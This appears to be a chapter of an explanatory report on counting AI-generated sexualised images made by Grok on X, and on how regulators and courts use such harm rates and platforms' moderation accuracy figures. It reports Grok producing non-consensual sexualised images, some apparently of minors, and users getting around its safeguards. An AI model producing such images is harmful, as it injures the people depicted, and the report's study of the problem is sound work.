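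The counts left out some of the worst material because they covered only what Grok posted publicly on X. AI Forensics also analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics sent images of suspected minors to French regulators and a hotline.

None of the figures is a count of offences. Bouchaud wrote that the AI Forensics report offered no legal assessment. The UK regulator Ofcom likewise referred only to content that "may amount to" illegal material when it opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

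Later accounts often dropped this caution. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), an article on lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia, likewise refers to "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images". Even Conger and colleagues call the images nonconsensual, though their models tested only for women and sexual content. AI Forensics also changed its own wording in its later policy brief, replacing "18 years old or younger" with "under 18" and describing 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok as requests for images.

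The figure for children changed most. By December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) referred to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 was an estimate, not a minimum, and sampling error alone means the true number could be 19,000. The estimate also counted images that met a campaign group's definition of sexualised, which is not the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

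### The case for counting quickly

A proper legal count would have come far too late. The lawyers in the study by Korre and colleagues took about 1.4 minutes per item. At that pace, one expert would need about 470 hours to assess 20,000 images under one country's law, and Grok was posting almost half a million images a day. Most experts also couldn't lawfully have assessed the worst images of children.

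Bouchaud collected the data on 2 January and AI Forensics published its findings three days later, before X restricted the feature. Until then, the public knew little about the scale of the problem beyond anecdotes and short tallies. Outsiders also had limited access to the data. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images made without consent.

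A rough figure is good enough when any plausible value would lead to the same decision. Whether 41% or 65% of Grok's images were sexualised, X had the same reason to restrict the tool at once. A court determining the number of offences or victims would need facts that none of these counts recorded.

The Center could have collected some of those facts in little extra time by asking its judge about underwear and swimwear separately and saving each user's request with the image. The requests would have helped distinguish edited photographs of real people from images of invented people, and some would have contained evidence about consent.

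A quick study can also reveal things that don't depend on an accurate rate. CIR warned that its one-hour snapshot was indicative and that keyword searches had biased the selection. But more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated language that served only to undress or degrade someone, and X could have started blocking those phrases immediately.

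## How do regulators and courts rely on such numbers?

The accuracy a harm rate needs depends on its use. A regulator may use one to open an inquiry, to check whether a company has reported what it must, or to show that the company broke the law, and a court may use one to set a penalty. A rough estimate is often enough to open an inquiry but far too imprecise to calculate a penalty at $2,500 per violation.

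### Opening an inquiry

Authorities began investigating Grok before the largest counts were published. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 because of widespread reports about the images. California announced an investigation the same week and ordered xAI to stop on 16 January, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published their counts on 22 January, although smaller counts had appeared earlier that month.

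At this stage, even a rate that is wrong by a factor of three does limited damage. If the true rate turns out to be low, the authority can close the case, and both sides will mainly have lost time. An inquiry also gives the authority access to better evidence. Ofcom, for example, can legally require X to hand over internal records that outside researchers did not have.

### Checking a reporting duty

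Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official EU language. Since 1 July 2025, Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 has prescribed common reporting templates that include accuracy, precision and recall (called sensitivity in earlier sections).

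Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could therefore count a removal as wrong only if a user had successfully appealed it. If a million removals led to 10,000 successful appeals, the platform would report 99% accuracy, no matter how many wrongful removals went unchallenged. Checking that figure against the number of successful appeals would be circular, because the figure was calculated from them.

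Recall is harder to measure than precision, because a sample of removed posts can't show how many violations the platform missed. Suppose a platform correctly removes 1,000 posts, of which its automated system found 900 and users reported 100. Dividing 900 by 1,000 gives an apparent recall of 90%. If another 1,000 violating posts are still online unnoticed, the system's real recall is 45%. The platform can discover this only by checking a sample of the posts it left up.

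### The first harmonised reports

The first reports to use the templates came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed the reports from eight large platforms. The table shows the overall figures the platforms reported. The last column is calculated from those figures, as explained below.

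| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages | 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country | Impossible |
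| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country | About 1% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | By country | About 59% |

Most of these figures look excellent, but they don't seem to measure the same thing. If a platform calculated all three from one set of items, they determine how common violations were in that set:

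share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

For TikTok, this gives a share of about 96%. A random sample of videos is unlikely to contain that many violations, so TikTok may have tested its system mostly on videos it had already identified as harmful. Facebook's figures imply a share of 1% or less, which is more plausible for ordinary posts. Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore be lower than TikTok's 93.8% because its test was harder and more realistic, not because its system was worse.

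Snapchat's figures for recall (95%), precision (94%) and accuracy (84%) can't all describe the same set of items. If its system correctly flagged 950 violations, 95% recall means it missed 50, and 94% precision means it made about 61 false flags. That makes 950 correct verdicts out of 1,061, or 89.5% accuracy. Any harmless items correctly left alone would only raise the accuracy, so it couldn't be as low as 84%. Snapchat may have used different items for different measures, averaged results from several systems, or defined accuracy in its own way. The same possibilities could affect the implied shares for the other platforms.

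If 1% of items were violations, a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, about the same as YouTube's 98.9% for users' content. The recall of 0.15% means YouTube's system caught about one violation in 670. Trujillo and colleagues note the extreme contrast with the recall for adverts and question whether the two recall figures are comparable.

The breakdown by language was also incomplete. X covered only 7 of the 24 official languages, and Pinterest provided no breakdown, perhaps because its content is mainly visual. Snapchat reported by country instead, explaining that it doesn't generally track the language of content. But a single figure for Belgium, which has three official languages, could hide a system that works well in Dutch and badly in French. For LinkedIn, Trujillo and colleagues give conflicting accounts, reporting 22 languages in their main analysis but a breakdown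 by country in their notes.

Even complete figures would provide little information about illegal content, because the platforms mostly enforce their own rules. X stated that illegality is never the basis for measures it takes on its own initiative. Only Snapchat systematically recorded when a post it removed under its own rules also involved illegal content, and it recorded this in 28.9% of cases.

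#### Did the common format help?

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) argues that the templates make it easier for researchers and journalists to compare platforms, whose reports previously differed in file formats and categories. The new categories also match those in the DSA Transparency Database, to which platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. According to the Commission, anyone can now check the reports against the database on a large scale.

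Trujillo and colleagues compared platforms' reports with the database and found large discrepancies. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions against users' content on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database contained only 170,000. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions after users' notices of illegal content, compared with 1.76 million in the database. Facebook's, Instagram's and Pinterest's figures for actions on their own initiative matched fairly well. A mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong, since a platform may interpret similar categories differently. Still, it gives a regulator a specific question to ask, as the Commission hoped.

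Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software validate every report before publication. The software could also check whether the three measures are mathematically compatible, which would have flagged Snapchat's figures. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a second round of reports from August 2026, so platforms may have since fixed some of these problems.

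Some reporting duties are much easier to check than accuracy. For example, the DSA requires platforms to submit their statements of reasons without undue delay. LinkedIn's typically arrived on the day of the decision, while the median delay for X was 30.9 days. Timestamps are enough to measure these delays, so nobody has to decide whether the posts were illegal.

### Finding a breach

Ofcom, which is investigating X, must establish whether the company failed to meet its duties under the UK's Online Safety Act. These include carrying out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content, taking proportionate measures to stop users from encountering the most serious kinds, and removing illegal content swiftly once the company knows about it. None of these duties sets a maximum rate of illegal images.

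A company that launched an image editor without assessing the risk could therefore be in breach even if only one image in 10,000 was illegal. A high rate doesn't prove a breach by itself, because the measures only have to be proportionate. To assess the duty to remove content swiftly, Ofcom needs to know when X learned of an image and when it took the image down.

A rate can still be important evidence. A company would struggle to defend an assessment that described the risk of intimate image abuse as low if its own tests had found that at least 5% of edited images were illegal. For this purpose, a reliable lower bound is more useful than a precise estimate, because the evaluator wouldn't need to know whether the true rate was 5% or 15%.

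The rate must also use the right legal test. Under section 192 of the Act, a platform should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all elements of an offence are present, including intent, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a platform may have to treat a larger share of images as illegal than would lead to a conviction.

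Ofcom narrowed the investigation in October 2026. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without a confirmed adult age could still reach pornography on X. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom set aside its assessment of the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any finding on them. The investigation now focuses on illegal content and was still open in early December. Before reaching a final decision against X, Ofcom would have to issue provisional findings and let the company respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

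In other enforcement cases, a breach may depend very little on a rate. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. Ofcom could establish both failures without estimating how many children had visited the site.

Estimating how well a moderation system works is harder than measuring how fast it works. In October, Ofcom (2026) received X's first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X was reviewing this content faster, but that Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal posts. A platform can measure its speed from its own records, but someone has to compare its decisions with reference labels to know whether they were right.

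In some cases, nobody disputes the harm. Minnesota banned providing AI tools that "nudify" people, and xAI asked a federal court to block the law. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that the court refused in September. In the passage Klasfeld quotes, the court called the harm undisputed and noted that xAI accepted the state's interest in curbing such images, so a more accurate count would have added little on that point.

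### Setting a penalty

Virginia and Oregon sued X, the developer of Grok and its parent company SpaceX under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026. The states argue that the companies misled people about safety. Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, describes Oregon's complaint as being about promoting the products as safe. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acts against users who try to get around its safeguards and adjusts its protections as they change tactics.

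Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proven (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Blair and Lewis describe the $2,500 as a maximum (*Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, 2026). Oregon wants the company to give up its profits from the tool (Nanguneri, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*, 2026). Those profits don't depend directly on how many images were illegal, so errors by an automated judge would matter much less for that remedy.

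#### How judge error would change the penalty

Suppose an image generator has made a million images, and a court imposes a $2,500 penalty for each illegal one. An automated judge assesses a random sample of 10,000 images, with the same results as in the running example. The true rate of illegal images is 1%. The table shows the total penalty under different ways of counting.

| Method | Illegal images | Penalty |
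|---|---|---|
| True number | 10,000 | $25 million |
| Reported rate of 2.88% | 28,800 | $72 million |
| Corrected rate, 500 lawful images in the validation set | 0 to 24,000 | $0 to $60 million |
| Corrected rate, 10,000 lawful images in the validation set | 5,000 to 15,000 | $12.5 million to $37.5 million |
| People check everything the judge flags among all million images | 9,000 | $22.5 million |

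Relying on the reported rate would make the company pay $47 million too much. Using 2.55%, the lower end of the ordinary 95% interval around that rate, would hardly help. The penalty would still be about $64 million, because the interval doesn't account for judge error.

In the last method in the table, the judge flags images and people decide which are illegal. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the state avoids penalties for lawful images and misses only the 1,000 illegal ones the judge failed to flag. At the pace of Korre and colleagues' legal experts, 1.4 minutes per item, checking 28,800 images would take about 670 hours. That is modest for a $22.5 million penalty, but only authorised people could lawfully view some of the images.

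#### What counts as one violation?

What a court counts as one violation could matter far more than the automated judge's errors. Virginia's case is about misleading consumers, so a court might not treat each image as a violation. It might instead count misled people or false statements, and neither count depends on the rate of illegal images. Blair and Lewis report that the state accuses the companies of misleading millions of Virginians. If a court counted every misled person and found a million of them, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. If it counted only ten false statements, the maximum would be $25,000.

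In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California case about pelvic mesh implants, the trial court imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each misleading communication, about $344 million in all. The appeal court reduced the total to $302 million. It removed the penalties for sales conversations because the state had estimated how many took place but hadn't proved what the company's employees said in them.

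#### How the Grok counts appear in lawsuits

AsiaOne reports that both state lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations. The City of Baltimore's earlier *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, cites the counts by the Center and the New York Times, as well as the hourly figure that Bloomberg reported. The city asks for the maximum penalty for each violation but doesn't state how many there were.

The city's wording changes within the document. The city first quotes the Center's estimate of 23,000 images that "appear to depict children" but later describes them as images "of children". It says in one paragraph that the New York Times's 1.8 million images show real women, men and children, and in another that they show women, which is what the newspaper counted. The city also dates the Center's 3 million images to the eleven days after Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December,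 although the Center's count began on 29 December.

The City of Baltimore also had to connect worldwide figures to its own residents. It assumed that they are as likely as other Americans to use X, and estimated that 175,000 to 180,000 of them have accounts. The population and user numbers it cites give about 173,000, which is a trivial difference, but the assumption may matter more. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many residents saw an illegal image.

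These problems don't necessarily weaken the city's main claim. Under the Maryland law that the city's ordinance follows, a deceptive practice is a violation whether or not it misled anyone. Also, a complaint only has to set out allegations, and the other side can test the evidence later. The differences in wording would matter more if the city used the same figures to calculate a penalty.

### Error rates as evidence in court

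In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed questions that federal courts can ask about scientific evidence, including whether the method has a known or potential error rate, whether anyone has tested it, and whether standards control its use. The courts have set no maximum error rate, so a method with frequent errors may be admissible if an expert can explain and account for them. Many states have similar rules. Maryland's highest court adopted the *Daubert* approach in 2020, while Virginia's courts apply their own rules.

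An automated judge has more than one error rate. The one in the running example misclassifies 2.1% of all images and 2% of lawful ones. It misses 10% of illegal images, and 69% of the images it flags are lawful. A party that wanted the court to trust the automated judge could truthfully quote the 2%, and its opponent the 69%. The court would need all four figures, along with evidence that they apply to the images in the case.

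#### Proposed Rule 707

A proposed rule for US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness. The evidence would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony under Rule 702, including sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. According to a draft note to the rule, courts should also consider whether a system's training data represents the population in the case.

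The committee responsible published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027, and the committee could still change or abandon it. The rule might make little difference to a dispute about a harm rate, because a party relying on a rate will usually call a statistician, whose testimony already has to satisfy Rule 702. It would matter more if a prosecutor offered an age estimator's result for a single photograph without anyone to explain it.

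#### Evidence from samples

Courts sometimes accept samples as proof. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a meat plant claimed pay for the time they spent putting on protective equipment. The company hadn't recorded that time, so an expert measured it for a sample of workers and calculated averages. The Supreme Court allowed this because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual case. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court had rejected a plan to decide a sample of discrimination claims and apply the average result to the rest, because this would have denied the company its defences to individual claims.

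The two cases suggest what each side might argue in a dispute over penalties for illegal images, though neither case was about such penalties. A state could say that it had to use a sample because the company kept no record of what users asked for. The company could reply that consent differs from one image to the next, so a sample can't show which images were illegal.

When auditors for Medicare, the US health insurance programme, find overpayments in a sample of a provider's claims, they usually demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the total overpayment, so sampling uncertainty mostly benefits the provider. For the image generator with 10,000 lawful images in its validation set, this rule would put the count at about 6,800 illegal images and the penalty at $17 million. The rule works here only because the corrected interval includes the uncertainty about the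 judge.

#### Guidance from standards bodies

General measurement standards support including the judge's errors in the uncertainty reported for a harm rate. Under the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which international standards organisations first published in 1993, laboratories should combine the uncertainty they calculate from repeated observations with uncertainty from other sources, such as instrument calibration. A harm rate whose interval covers only sampling error doesn't meet that standard. The US standards institute NIST also recommends, in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), that tests of AI systems come with measures of uncertainty. Neither document prescribes how to correct an automated judge or how many reference labels to collect.

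### What to publish for each use

A published rate needs more supporting detail when its use has more serious consequences. The table lists a suggested minimum for each use, and each row adds to the ones above it.

| Use | What to publish | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | The definition, the period, the source of the items, and examples that people have confirmed | The judge's error rates |
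| Checking a reporting duty | How the company sampled both flagged and unflagged items, who labelled them, and the results for each language | Whether each item was illegal |
| Finding a breach | The law applied, a corrected rate or a lower bound with its uncertainty, and the share of items that users in the country concerned could see | The exact number of illegal items |
| Setting a penalty | The unit of violation, and either a list of confirmed items or a sampling plan that the other side can check | Items left out of the penalty |

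The most useful addition to the EU templates would be the four counts needed to calculate all the measures: correct flags, false flags, misses, and items correctly left unflagged. Readers could then see how many items the platform tested and how many were violations, and could calculate confidence intervals. A recall of 93% has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to nearly 100% if the platform caught 14 of 15 violations, but about 92% to 94% if it caught 1,400 of 1,500.

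Platforms would also have to declare a precision target in advance to make the appeals check possible. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing the share of removals that users were able to appeal.

### The cost of demanding more

Measuring recall in every EU language would be expensive. Estimating a 1% rate to within half its value takes 1,500 random labels per language, or 36,000 for 24 languages. At the legal experts' pace, that is about 840 hours of work for one category of harm in one report. Each language's sample would still contain only about 15 violations, too few to measure recall precisely. Large platforms can afford this much labeling, but it could overwhelm a small one.

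Companies might also respond by choosing easier tests. Ranking the platforms by published recall would put Facebook far below TikTok, although Facebook's figures seem to come from more realistic material. Facebook could probably raise its reported recall considerably without improving its moderation, by testing mostly on posts it had already identified as violations. A duty to declare targets similarly tempts platforms to set low ones, since a promise of 90% precision is easier to meet than a promise of 97%.

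Litigation gives companies a reason not to measure. If a company finds that 5% of the images its tool generates are illegal and keeps it running, that finding can help a state prove that the company's violations were wilful, while a competitor that never checked has no such record. Keeping test results secret from courts would remove this disincentive, but it would also deprive victims of some of the best evidence.

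A better solution is to make measurement compulsory and specify the sample, so that a company can't protect itself by not measuring. Regulators would also have to impose large fines for missing figures. A company that expects its data to lead to a £700,000 fine won't hand them over if the fine for withholding them is £30,000.
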